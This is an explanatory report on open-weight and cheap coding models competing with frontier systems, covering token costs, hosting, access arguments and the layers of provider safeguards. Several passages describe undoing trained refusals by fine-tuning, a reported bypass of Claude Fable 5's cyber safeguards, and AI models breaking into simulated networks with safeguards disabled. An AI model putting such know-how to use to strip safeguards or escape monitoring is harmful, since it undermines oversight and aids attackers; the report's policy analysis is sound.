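# Open-weight and low-cost coding models as rivals to frontier systems: effects on access and safety oversight

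## What open-weight and low-cost coding models are, and what they cost to use

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download and run. A closed model is available only through services that its developer controls or licenses. By late 2026 open-weight models, most of them Chinese, had become good enough at programming to compete for everyday software work with frontier models, the most capable models publicly available at a given date. Many open-weight models, and some closed ones, cost far less to use than frontier models. According to Outlook Business, the Chinese developer DeepSeek received 25.4% of text requests on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many models, in the week beginning 14 September 2026, more than Google or OpenAI. OpenRouter attracts customers who like to switch between models, so the figure is weak evidence of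 AI use worldwide.

Some people expect this competition to widen access and restrain powerful suppliers. Others fear that capability will spread faster than the measures against its misuse, or that other countries will come to depend on Chinese developers. Low prices and openness raise different concerns about misuse, because a developer can monitor how people use a cheap closed model but not how they use a downloaded copy.

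### What a coding agent does

A language model takes in text and produces text. A coding agent is a program that runs such a model in a loop. The program sends the model a task and a list of tools for actions such as opening a file, editing it or running a test. The model returns a tool call. The program carries it out, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back for the next step. The loop continues until the model returns a message that the work is finished or the program reaches a limit.

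Companies bill for this by the token, the unit of text that a model reads or writes. Moonshot AI's *Model Pricing* equates one token with roughly three to four characters of English. Because the agent resends the conversation at every step, total input grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. If each step adds 2,000 tokens of code, test results and commentary, the conversation is 126,000 tokens long after 63 steps, about the length of a novel. But the model has received 2,000 tokens, then 4,000, then 6,000 and so on, for a total of a little over 4 million.

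In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured the token use of coding agents by running eight models four times each on 500 real software problems. The agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-turn chat about code. In Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs, exploring the code and writing the fix took up nearly two thirds of the steps, and testing took up another sixth. Costs were hard to predict, as the most expensive of the four runs on a problem cost on average about twice as much as the cheapest. Accuracy rose a little from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off, while the expensive runs involved more repeated viewing and editing of the same files.

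Providers reduce the cost of this repetition by caching. When the beginning of a request matches text they recently processed, they reuse the stored work and charge a much lower rate for that part. Even at the discount, cached text was the largest item in Sonnet 4.5's bill at every stage of the work. On the afternoon of 1 December 2026, requests to DeepSeek's own service averaged about 98,000 input tokens, and 97.2% of input came from the cache, according to company data in HK01's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰推理代碼 罕見披露國產晶片真實性能及收入*. The imaginary session of 63 steps gives almost the same share, since only 126,000 of its 4 million tokens are new.

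### Openness and price

A model's openness, meaning who can hold a copy of its weights, varies independently of the price charged to run it, as these list prices from autumn 2026 show. List prices are the published rates per million tokens, given here for uncached input and for output.

| | Cheap | Dear |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash: $0.15 / $0.60 | Kimi K3: $3 / $15 |
| Closed | GPT-5.6 Luna: $0.20 / $1.20 | Claude Fable 5.2: $8 / $40 |

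The first three come from Franzen's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (2026), and the last from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. DeepSeek's rates are for off-peak hours, and it charges double for seven hours each weekday. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, is downloadable but costs more than Claude Sonnet 5.5, a closed model that Anthropic's *Pricing* lists at $2 and $10. Discussions of "cheap open models" tend to miss Luna, for which OpenAI charges a twentieth as much for input as it does for GPT-5.6 Sol, from the same family. A customer who moves from Sol to Luna saves nearly as much per token as one who moves to DeepSeek, and OpenAI can still inspect and refuse the requests.

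Chinese companies supply most of the prominent open-weight coding models: DeepSeek, Moonshot (the Kimi series), Z.ai (GLM), Alibaba (Qwen) and the phone maker Xiaomi (MiMo). Developers elsewhere include Meta (Llama), Amazon (Ergo), the French company Mistral and the American start-up Thinking Machines (Inkling). The models vary widely in size. Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-Next has 80 billion parameters, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has 552 billion and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. All three use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only a fraction of the parameters is used for each token. The Qwen model uses 3 billion and K3 uses 104 billion. The number of active parameters largely determines how much computing each token takes, but the machine must hold all the parameters in memory.

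Open-weight models are usually less open than ordinary open-source software. Downloads usually omit the training data and training code, so outsiders can run and alter the model but cannot rebuild it or examine what went into it. DeepSeek releases V4.1 Flash under the MIT licence and Alibaba uses Apache 2.0 for its open Qwen models, and both licences permit almost any use. Moonshot wrote its own licence for Kimi K3.1 Pro, K3's successor. A company that sells access to the model and takes in more than $20 million a year must sign an agreement with Moonshot, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, and the largest products must display the model's name.

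Developers also decide whether and when to publish weights for each model. Moonshot began selling K3.1 Pro as a hosted service on 23 October 2026 but published the weights only in early November, so until then its most capable model was in practice closed. On 3 December, DeepSeek published a policy reserving the right to withhold weights it judges too risky, according to AiF's *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой?*, although the company says it remains committed to openness.

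### What a session costs

DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* states the billing rule in its simplest form: the number of tokens times the price. With three kinds of token at three prices, the cost of a session is

cost = uncached input × its price + cached input × its price + output × its price.

The table shows what a session with 4 million input tokens and 60,000 output tokens would cost at list prices from November 2026. Output includes any reasoning that the model writes before it answers. The calculation assumes that 80% of the input is cached, which gives 3.2 million cached tokens and 0.8 million uncached. The last column instead uses the 97.2% cache share that DeepSeek reported from its live traffic.

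| Model | Uncached input | Cached input | Output | Total | Total at 97.2% cached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, off-peak | $0.12 | $0.01 | $0.04 | $0.17 | $0.06 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $1.60 | $0.64 | $0.60 | $2.84 | $1.60 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $3.20 | $0.64 | $1.20 | $5.04 | $2.43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $6.40 | $0.64 | $2.40 | $9.44 | $4.07 |

Exame's *Kimi K3.1 Pro chega com foco em programação e API mais barata* (2026) reported K3.1 Pro's launch prices as $2 for input and $10 for output. The table's cached rate of $0.20 for the model is an assumption based on K3, for which Moonshot charges a tenth of the input price for cached input. Anthropic's cached rate for both Claude models is also $0.20, and DeepSeek's is $0.003.

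On these figures, the Fable session costs 57 times as much as the DeepSeek session and a little over three times as much as the K3.1 Pro session. Better caching narrows the gap between Fable and K3.1 Pro, because their costs then differ only on output and the small amount of input that is still new. The formula also leaves out the fee some providers charge for storing text in the cache. Anthropic charges $10 per million tokens instead of $8 for input that it stores for five minutes, according to *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026). If the agent stored all its new input, the Fable session would cost $11.04.

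Models use different numbers of tokens for the same work, which the comparisons above don't account for. Cost per task is therefore the better measure. *Kimi K3 vs Claude Sonnet 5*, by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, calculates it as a weighted average over the firm's test suite, counting input, cached input, cache storage, reasoning and answers at their respective prices. By this measure, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost about $0.27 per task and GPT-5.6 Sol $1.99, according to Outlook Business. The difference is sevenfold, compared with seventeenfold for the average price per token. Kimi K3's list prices were 25% below Sol's, but its tasks cost about the same, at $2.

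Moonshot priced its next release, K3.1 Pro, a third below K3, but the cost per task stayed about the same. If the mix of input and output tokens was also the same, K3.1 Pro must have used about 50% more tokens per task.

Newer models do not always use more tokens. OhmyNews' *중국 AI기업들, 미국 GPU로부터 독립하는 4가지 방식* reports that Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, released in November 2026, used nearly half as many tokens per attempt as before in tests of agents, and that its cost per task fell by 58%. Token use also depends on the kind of work. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Kimi K3 used 21% fewer output tokens than its predecessor, K2.6, on Artificial Analysis's general index. But in a test of long office assignments, published four days later, K3 used 120,000 output tokens per task against 42,000 for K2.6, and took 83 steps against 54 (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

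Most providers let customers choose how much effort a model puts into a task, and this setting can make a model with a lower list price cost more to use. In Anthropic's tests on FrontierCode 2.0, which measures whether a code change is good enough to merge into a real project, Fable 5.2 at high effort averaged $6.72 a task. Opus 5.5, at half the list price, averaged $12.82 at maximum effort for nearly the same score. Fable at maximum effort cost $44.70 a task and scored lower than it did one setting down. Token counts for the same text also vary, since each developer divides text in its own way, and Anthropic changed its method with Claude Opus 4.7.

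### Renting from a host or running the weights

A host is a company that runs a model on its own computers and sells access to it. Anyone with suitable machines can host an open-weight model if its licence allows, so hosts compete to sell access to the same model. Merge's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* lists nine hosts, including DeepSeek, with peak prices from $0.135 to $0.30 for input and from $0.42 to $1.20 for output. A host that matches DeepSeek on those two rates may still be more expensive for an agent if it charges more for cached input. Baseten charges $0.03 for cached input, five times DeepSeek's peak rate.

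Competition lowers the price of some models but not others. Xiaomi charges $1 and $3 for MiMo-V2.5-Pro, while Doubleword's *MiMo V2.5 Pro* lists the same weights at $0.44 and $0.87. Doubleword's *Kimi K3* lists the same prices as Moonshot, with discounts only for customers who can wait. Moonshot's licence terms and the model's size may both discourage hosts from undercutting Moonshot. Marketplace prices also change from day to day, so any comparison needs a date. overfeed.news' *DeepSeek AI Updates Pricing for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 Amid Official Release* (2026) recorded six changes to V4.1 Flash's price on OpenRouter between 17 and 26 November, with the input price ranging from $0.02 to $0.15.

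Users can instead run the weights themselves. A single powerful workstation can be enough for a small model such as Qwen3-Coder-Next. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and an Nvidia H200, a widely used data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so it takes twelve chips just to hold them. Moonshot recommends 64 or more. The extra chips increase speed and hold many users' conversations at once. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash needs a machine with eight chips in practice, according to the hosting company Yotta Labs (2026).

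Owning the hardware pays only above a certain number of sessions a month. This break-even point is the monthly cost of the hardware divided by the price of a rented session. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Performance per Dollar* puts an H200 at $1.22 an hour for a large cloud company that owns its chips, so running 64 of them for a month (730 hours) costs about $57,000. K3.1 Pro has the same number of parameters as K3 and presumably needs similar hardware. At $2.84 for a rented session, the break-even point is about 20,000 sessions a month, or about 120 programmers each starting eight sessions every working day. With caching as effective as DeepSeek's, a rented session costs less and the break-even point rises to about 36,000.

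Eight chips to run DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost about $7,100 a month. Its host charges $0.17 a session, so self-hosting saves money only above about 43,000 sessions a month. Saving money by self-hosting is harder with the cheaper model because its host already charges so little. These estimates also understate the cost of self-hosting, because they leave out engineers and spare machines, assume that the hardware can keep up with the load, and use a cost per chip that a smaller company renting from a cloud provider could not match.

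A host's main advantage is that it keeps its chips busy. DeepSeek calculated that during the busy afternoon of 1 December, each Huawei chip serving V4.1 Flash brought in about 118 yuan an hour at off-peak prices, and each chip of an unnamed competing brand about 318 yuan. These sums are about $18 and $48 if converted using the off-peak input price, which is 1 yuan in TechNode's *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash* (2026) and $0.15 on the dollar price list. Lianhe Zaobao's *DeepSeek公开华为晶片推理数据 国产算力商业化提速* notes that the profit is unknown because DeepSeek did not disclose the cost of chips, energy and maintenance. But only steady traffic from many customers produces that much revenue, and a company with its own cluster also pays for the nights and weekends when it sits idle. Most organisations that run a large model themselves will need a reason besides cost,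 such as keeping their code on their own premises.

### The layers of safeguard

The choice between renting and self-hosting also settles who is in a position to notice misuse. A safeguard is a measure that stops or detects harmful use. Developers and hosts can apply four layers, in this order:

1. Refusals trained into the model. The developer trains the model to decline certain requests, for instance to write working malware. This behaviour is part of the weights.
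2. Filters on requests and answers. Separate software checks the text going in and coming out, and blocks it or passes the request to a weaker model.
3. Account monitoring. The provider keeps records and looks for patterns across many requests, each of which might look harmless alone.
4. Withdrawal of access. The provider suspends a customer, or limits the model to customers it has vetted.

Claude Fable 5.2 shows how the later layers work on a closed model. When Anthropic's filters flag a request about cybersecurity or biology, an older, less capable Claude model usually answers it instead. Anthropic keeps customers' data for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse, though eligible customers can arrange for it to keep none. It reserves Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with different safeguards, for vetted users in cybersecurity and the life sciences.

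Provider-side monitoring, which consists of filters and account monitoring, requires a provider between the user and the model. For a closed model, the provider is the developer or a company it has licensed. For a rented open-weight model, it is the host, which may have had no part in training the model and may check a great deal or nothing. Someone who runs the weights at home has no provider. Provider-side monitoring does not depend on the model's price. OpenAI can filter and log requests to Luna, at $0.20 per million tokens, just as it can requests to Sol, at $4.

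## The case that cheap open models widen access and restrain powerful suppliers

A provider that can filter requests and close accounts can also raise its prices, change its terms or retire a model that customers depend on. Supporters of open-weight models want users to have an alternative. In *Owners, not renters*, Raffi Krikorian, chief technology officer of Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, compares users of closed AI to tenants: "The landlord can change the terms anytime". Mozilla grew out of an earlier contest with a dominant supplier, Microsoft, whose Internet Explorer once had 95% of the browser market.

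Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who campaigns for American open models through the ATOM Project, expects both open and closed models to prosper. In the newsletter Interconnects, Lambert predicts that the leading closed developers will form an oligopoly like the one in cloud computing. Lambert thinks open models will produce more value overall, but that many companies will share it.

Some supporters also have commercial reasons. In July 2026, 35 companies signed an open letter urging Washington not to over-restrict open models (Krikorian, *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, 2026). Its backers included Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia, which sells chips for running both open and closed models. In *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, Forlini (2026) asked whether their support was genuine.

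### Many sellers of the same model

The argument about price starts with competition between hosts of the same open model, which closed models largely lack. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, found 16 hosts offering DeepSeek-V3 on OpenRouter but only two companies, OpenAI and Microsoft, offering GPT-5. Five services sold Claude Sonnet 4, all at the same price, which suggests that Anthropic set it. A host that raises its price for DeepSeek-V3 risks losing customers to 15 others offering the same model.

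In the summer of 2025, closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million input tokens, weighted by use, and open models cost $0.23. Nagle and Yue attribute most of this difference to competition, but their evidence is weak. Open models with more hosts did tend to be cheaper, but the correlation between the number of hosts and the logarithm of the price was only −0.23, so the number of hosts accounts for about 5% of the variation. Hosts also have no training costs to recover, and small models are cheap to run whoever sells them. Open weights do not guarantee price competition either, since Moonshot and Doubleword charge identical prices for Kimi K3.

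Cheap open models may also hold down the prices of closed ones, because dissatisfied customers can switch to them. Nagle and Yue consider this likely but could not establish it from their data.

### The savings that customers forgo

Nagle and Yue estimate that customers could have saved $24.8 billion in 2025 by switching to open models. For each week from June to August, they looked for an open model that cost less and scored higher on a benchmark than each closed model in use on OpenRouter. Where they found one, they assumed all the closed model's traffic moved to it and multiplied the number of tokens by the difference in price. For example, GPT-4.1 cost $2.00 per million tokens and scored 46% on LiveCodeBench, a set of problems from programming competitions. Alibaba's Qwen3 235B cost $0.18 and scored 52%, but customers used GPT-4.1 far more.

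They repeated the exercise with four benchmarks and three rules for choosing among suitable open models. Total spending fell by between 57% and 80%, with a median of 70.6%. OpenRouter handles only about 1% of the market, so Nagle and Yue applied the median to an estimate of all spending on such services:

0.706 × $35.1 billion ≈ $24.8 billion.

Their projection of $35.1 billion is based on a survey of 150 companies by the investment firm Menlo Ventures. With other estimates of the market's size and the possible saving, the figure ranges from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion.

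Customers may have had good reasons to forgo these savings. Nagle and Yue list several, including reliability that benchmarks miss, the cost of adapting software to a new model, and having an established supplier to hold responsible. They add that some customers may not have known about the alternatives, and they cannot tell how much each factor matters. The calculation also assumes that the replacement model would use the same number of tokens, which is often untrue.

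Part of the saving doesn't require open models, because some customers could have moved to a cheaper closed model, such as one of Google's Flash Lite series. Nagle and Yue also estimate that if open models had disappeared and their users had switched to the cheapest closed model that was at least as good, those users would have paid between $350 million and $1.23 billion more. This range is a better guide to what open models were already saving people in 2025, and it is at most a twentieth of the headline figure. But it takes closed models' prices as given, so it omits any pressure that open models put on those prices.

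Customers have since moved towards open models. These models' share of OpenRouter's tokens averaged 21% in Nagle and Yue's data and passed half by mid-2026, according to @IT's *中国製AIが上位を占有、米国製AIに3倍差* (2026). Krikorian's claim that open models do a third of the world's AI work for 4% of the money appears to combine OpenRouter's token share in late 2025 with its revenue share from the previous summer.

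Savings at individual companies also need careful interpretation. Carey (2026), in *Mozilla Report*, describes how the payments company Stripe cut its costs by 73% after moving to open models that it runs itself. But Stripe now handles 50 million calls a day on a third of the chips it needed before, so at least part of the saving came from using its machines more efficiently.

### Models that no one can withdraw

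On 12 June 2026 the US government directed Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for foreign nationals, including those inside the United States. Officials were worried about a way to bypass the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for some cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers instead of trying to separate customers by nationality, according to the National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available.

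Krikorian cites the episode as proof that users of closed models can lose them overnight. Surman (2026), in *Mozilla President*, says it showed governments that one country can cut off the rest. Someone who rents an open-weight model can also lose a host, but can usually find another, and a downloaded copy keeps working. That troubles supporters of restriction, because the US government withdrew access for fear of misuse and could not have done so with a model that people had already downloaded.

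Running the weights also lets an organisation keep its code and records on its own machines. At least eight jurisdictions have restricted hosted services, yet @IT reports that companies kept using Chinese models by banning the hosted service and running the weights themselves. Mozilla counts 47 countries that restrict foreign processing of critical work. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* gives the ability to audit and modify a model as another reason for adoption, though the missing training data limits what an audit can find.

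### Who gains access

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) opens with people whom commercial developers have little reason to serve. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that made them. Farmers in East Africa diagnose disease in cassava leaves with a model that runs offline on a phone. A public consortium in Switzerland trained a national model and released its data and code as well as its weights. These cases are a good argument for local control, but the first two involve small specialised models and provide little evidence about who can use a coding agent.

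For many countries, computing power is the main constraint. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites research that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the graphics chips (GPUs) that AI models normally run on. Gomes argues that governments and companies elsewhere can download small models, run them on ordinary servers and adapt them to local needs. But these small models do not rival the frontier. In September 2026 the best open model that fitted on one GPU scored 23 points below the leading closed model on Artificial Analysis's index, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Most people must still rent the strongest open models, though they gain a lower price and a choice of host.

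Evidence on companies comes from a survey that Mozilla ran with the research firm SlashData in May 2026. It covered 1,494 developers who were adding AI features to their applications. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* gives these results:

| | Open models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Developers using them | 79% | 71% |
| Users who run them in production | 51% | 63% |
| The same, at firms of 2–50 people | 53% | 54% |
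| The same, at firms of over 1,000 | 57% | 73% |

Small firms get open models into finished products about as often as closed ones, while large firms succeed much more often with closed models, according to figures covering 954 professional developers. Use of open models was highest in Greater China and the rest of East Asia, at 89%, compared with 70% in Western Europe.

SlashData attributes the gap in production to the work of running a model, because developers complained of infrastructure costs (27%) and security or compliance (26%) more often than of poor performance (17%). However, @IT reports that poor performance was the complaint that most clearly distinguished developers who had given up on open models from those who had stayed, with a difference of 12 percentage points, just ahead of difficulty integrating the model with existing systems.

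The survey cannot show how many people gained access they would otherwise have lacked, because every respondent was already building with AI and half used both kinds of model. Mozilla also has a stake in the result. Tom's Hardware notes that Krikorian described the report to TIME as partly advocacy. According to Charter97's *Mozilla собирает «Альянс повстанцев» из ИИ, чтобы противостоять гигантам индустрии* (2026), critics said the report paid little attention to risks such as deepfakes and the discovery of software flaws. Still, Mozilla published the lower production rates for open models alongside the favourable figures.

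Researchers have the clearest need for the weights themselves, because a lower price would not fix the problems that closed models cause them. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, explain that a closed model can change between experiments. When OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the spring of 2023, scores on a test of recognising prime numbers shifted by as much as 60%. OpenAI has since retired both GPT-3.5 versions tested, so nobody can repeat the work on them. Hidden instructions and filters also make it hard to tell what the model itself contributed to an answer, and researchers need the weights to study its internal workings.

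There is much less evidence about students. Yepis's *Are young developers the driving force behind open-source AI?* reports a generational divide in a Stack Overflow survey of more than 1,000 developers and technologists, but the survey measured preferences rather than access. A student who just wants an inexpensive coding assistant may do equally well with a cheap closed model such as GPT-5.6 Luna.

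### Whether restricting weights would prevent misuse

Gomes argues that closed models share a weakness that others cite as a reason to restrict open weights. Users can remove a model's refusals by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a small set of examples. In a 2024 study that Gomes cites, researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to undo the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo with as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20. The attack also worked on Meta's open-weight Llama 2. Keeping weights secret therefore doesn't prevent the attack if the developer sells fine-tuning.

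Gomes also expects restrictions to drive people towards channels that nobody monitors. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that staff were using forbidden AI tools. Both examples show people evading bans, but neither concerns a ban on releasing weights. The forbidden tools in the survey were public ones, and many of these have a provider that can monitor their use.

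The stronger reply to Gomes is that a closed provider can respond to an attack. When a customer fine-tunes a closed model, the provider holds both the training examples and the altered model. It can screen the examples, test the result, watch how the customer uses it and shut it down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, similarly argued to the US Congress in 2023 that once weights are public, no one can monitor abuse or revoke access. Gomes concedes that subsidised access to monitored cloud services would keep more activity open to auditing. The paper instead proposes releasing weights widely and building checks into the chips that run them.

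Krikorian replies to Amodei that a developer can cut off only its own customers, and that the people Amodei fears were never customers. Two million open models are already on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. This is a good reason to expect little from restrictions on models already in circulation. The argument is weaker for a new model more capable than any of those, or for misusers who would use a closed service if they could not download something as good.

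### What the argument depends on

This view holds only if the misuse that release adds is small compared with the gains in access, and if open models are good enough for most of the work that people now give to closed ones. Krikorian thinks they are, and in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* likens using frontier models for everyday tasks to "driving a Ferrari to Whole Foods". Lambert is more cautious, writing in Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* that many of the most impressive gains in closed models don't appear on public benchmarks. Published scores may therefore overstate how well open models compare.

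Users must also be able to switch in practice. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) argue in *If open source is to win, it must go public* that open weights alone cannot ensure this, because only a few organisations can supply the computing power, further training and oversight that a model needs. They want governments to build public infrastructure to provide these. Krikorian worries more about the software around the model, which stores a user's history and decides what an agent may do. A company that controls this software could lock customers in even if the model itself were open.

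Some organisations already have fewer models to choose from. Several people told Understanding AI, for *The best Chinese open-weight models*, that their organisations could not use Chinese models for branding or compliance reasons. That excludes Alibaba's Qwen, which the ATOM Project found had become the world's most downloaded model family.

Finally, the supply of new open models depends on someone continuing to pay for training. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, estimate that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs, so developers must be counting on longer-term returns. Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, suspects that Chinese state support plays a part. Artzi adds that if open developers rely on distillation, training their models on the outputs of closed ones, then closed developers are bearing much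 of the cost. In that case, competition that cut deeply into closed developers' revenue could slow progress in open models too.

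## The case that release spreads capability faster than safeguards

The case against releasing the weights of highly capable models starts from the fact that no one can take a downloaded model away from a criminal, just as no supplier can take one away from a company that relies on it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of evidence for governments that drew on more than 100 experts, presents this case. The *2026 Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which sets priorities for safety research, also takes it up. Contributors to the Singapore document include staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell closed models, and of Alibaba, which publishes open ones.

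Commentators differ on how close the danger is. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter, discusses it at length in *On Kimi K3* (2026). Krywko reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (2026) that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, is now head of strategic futures at OpenAI.

### From release to misuse

Releasing weights is irreversible. Sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual misusers, but a determined person can find another copy. Flaws are hard to fix for the same reason. A closed developer that learns of a way round its safeguards can fix the problem for every customer at once, whereas an open-weight developer can publish a corrected version, but anyone with bad intentions can keep using the old one.

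The developer also can no longer see who uses the model. If one host turns a customer away, the customer can try a less strict host or run a private copy. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for dangerous capabilities, concludes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that releasing a highly cyber-capable model creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

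Some safeguards do come with the weights. Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data, and in the Singapore Consensus Bengio and colleagues describe this as currently the hardest safeguard to strip out after release. Trained refusals are weaker, because users can often undo them by fine-tuning. Most people who want a model without refusals don't even need to do this themselves. Hugging Face already offers thousands of altered versions of advanced models, according to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*

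If a closed developer trains a model that can break into company networks, it can withhold the model, or sell access and watch for misuse, but neither measure affects other developers' models. Once an open-weight model reaches the same level, anyone with enough hardware can use the capability unobserved. The time open-weight models take to catch up is called the capability gap. AISI regards it as preparation time for defenders, who can use the closed model to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have an equivalent.

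Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *Import AI 465* (2026) that most AI policy assumes a few companies control the powerful models and can screen requests or check customers' identities. He argues that releasing the weights of a model like Kimi K3 undermines that assumption, though he also expects the release to bring a vast range of benefits.

### A deadline for repairs

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that it was the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of a 32-step attack on a company network, and that it succeeded in six of ten attempts. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

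The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 completed the same attack once in ten attempts that July, in tests by AISI and its American counterpart. Moonshot released the weights by 27 July, as it had promised, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. So within 16 weeks of Anthropic's announcement, people could download a model that occasionally completed the attack.

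One success in ten is far below Mythos Preview's performance, but it may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, ten independent attempts would succeed at least once about 65% of the time. Both percentages are rough because the 10% is based on a single success. The simulation also had no defenders to notice failed attempts, as real networks may.

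Defenders can easily spend 16 weeks fixing flaws they already know about. Aspen Digital's *beyond model restrictions* describes a scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects that found 23,019 possible vulnerabilities. Of these, 1,587 proved to be genuine flaws of high or critical severity, and Anthropic reported an estimated 530 to the projects' maintainers. By 22 May the maintainers had patched 75, and several had asked Anthropic to slow down. They would have needed to patch almost 50 a week to finish the other 455 before K3's weights were due, and each patch would still protect only those who installed it.

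A closed developer can give defenders a head start by limiting access to a new model. *Moonshot's Red Queen* (2026) argues that two months of restricted access made sense when open models were at least six months behind. If open developers depend on distillation, the restriction may delay them as well, because they need the new model's outputs. But a closed developer gains less by waiting as the gap between closed and open models shrinks.

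On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into a better-protected simulated network, Zero Energy, in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, nobody was actively defending the network, and a misconfigured router gave the models an easier start than AISI intended.

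In July, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind frontier models in cybersecurity. Later in the year, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the gap at six to seven months. If the gap is four to seven months, an open-weight model would reach the level announced in December between April and July 2027, or earlier if counted from when OpenAI released the models. This is only an extrapolation, and AISI had warned in July that past gaps might not predict how soon open models would repeat the latest jumps in capability.

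Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the Zero Energy results by urging organisations to deal with vulnerabilities "within hours, not days", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. It added that the results did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

### Why coding ability matters

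A coding agent fixes a bug by reading unfamiliar code, guessing at the cause, finding an input that makes the program fail, and changing the code until the failure stops. An attacker takes much the same steps to make the program fail, then looks for a way to use the failure to control the machine. Mowshowitz calls coding and cyber work "largely the same skill". AISI's account of Zero Energy fits this description, as the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools.

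Defenders benefit from the overlap too. Bengio and colleagues cite Google's Big Sleep, an agent that looks for unknown flaws and reportedly foiled an attempt to exploit one in 2025, but they caution that similar tools can help attackers. The Singapore Consensus, also by Bengio and colleagues, reports that new models abruptly raised the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. Whether such discoveries make software safer depends on who makes them and how quickly maintainers respond.

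But models that code well are not always good at exploiting software flaws. Ball judged K3 to be about as good at agentic coding as the best public models of early 2026. Yet The Decoder reports that in a test of 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, K3 scored 32.2%, compared with 76.2% for the leading American models. K3 never gained full control of the target system, while the American models did so on 20 of the flaws.

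One possible explanation is that Moonshot trained K3 partly on answers from a Claude model that refuses many cyber tasks, which would have given K3 fewer examples of such tasks to learn from. Mowshowitz, however, expects much of the skill to carry over from ordinary coding. If the explanation is right, safeguards on closed models also slow the spread of cyberattack skills to open ones.

The overlap also makes it hard to filter requests one at a time. A maintainer and a thief may both ask a model to find a memory error and show that it can be exploited. A filter strict enough to stop every thief will also stop some maintainers. Account monitoring can help tell them apart, but not when they use private copies of the model.

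### The marginal-risk test

Most powerful tools carry some risk of misuse, so the argument needs a way to identify the releases that matter. One approach is to estimate marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies make possible. Bengio and colleagues consider this useful but hard in practice. The estimate depends on what the release is compared with, who the user is and how long a period it covers.

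K3 completed an average of 17 steps of The Last Ones, a clear increase in capability over GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model AISI had tested before it, which completed 11. Leading closed models averaged 28.5 steps with their safeguards disabled. Compared with them, K3 offered attackers no new capability, but it let attackers use the capability it had without a provider monitoring them. An assessment of capability alone would not account for this difference.

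The added risk also depends on who uses the model. A well-funded intelligence service may gain little because it already has its own experts and tools. A novice has more to gain, but mainly from a model that can do most of the work on its own. Mowshowitz puts Mythos in a different category from other models because it can combine the steps of an attack and carry them out autonomously at scale.

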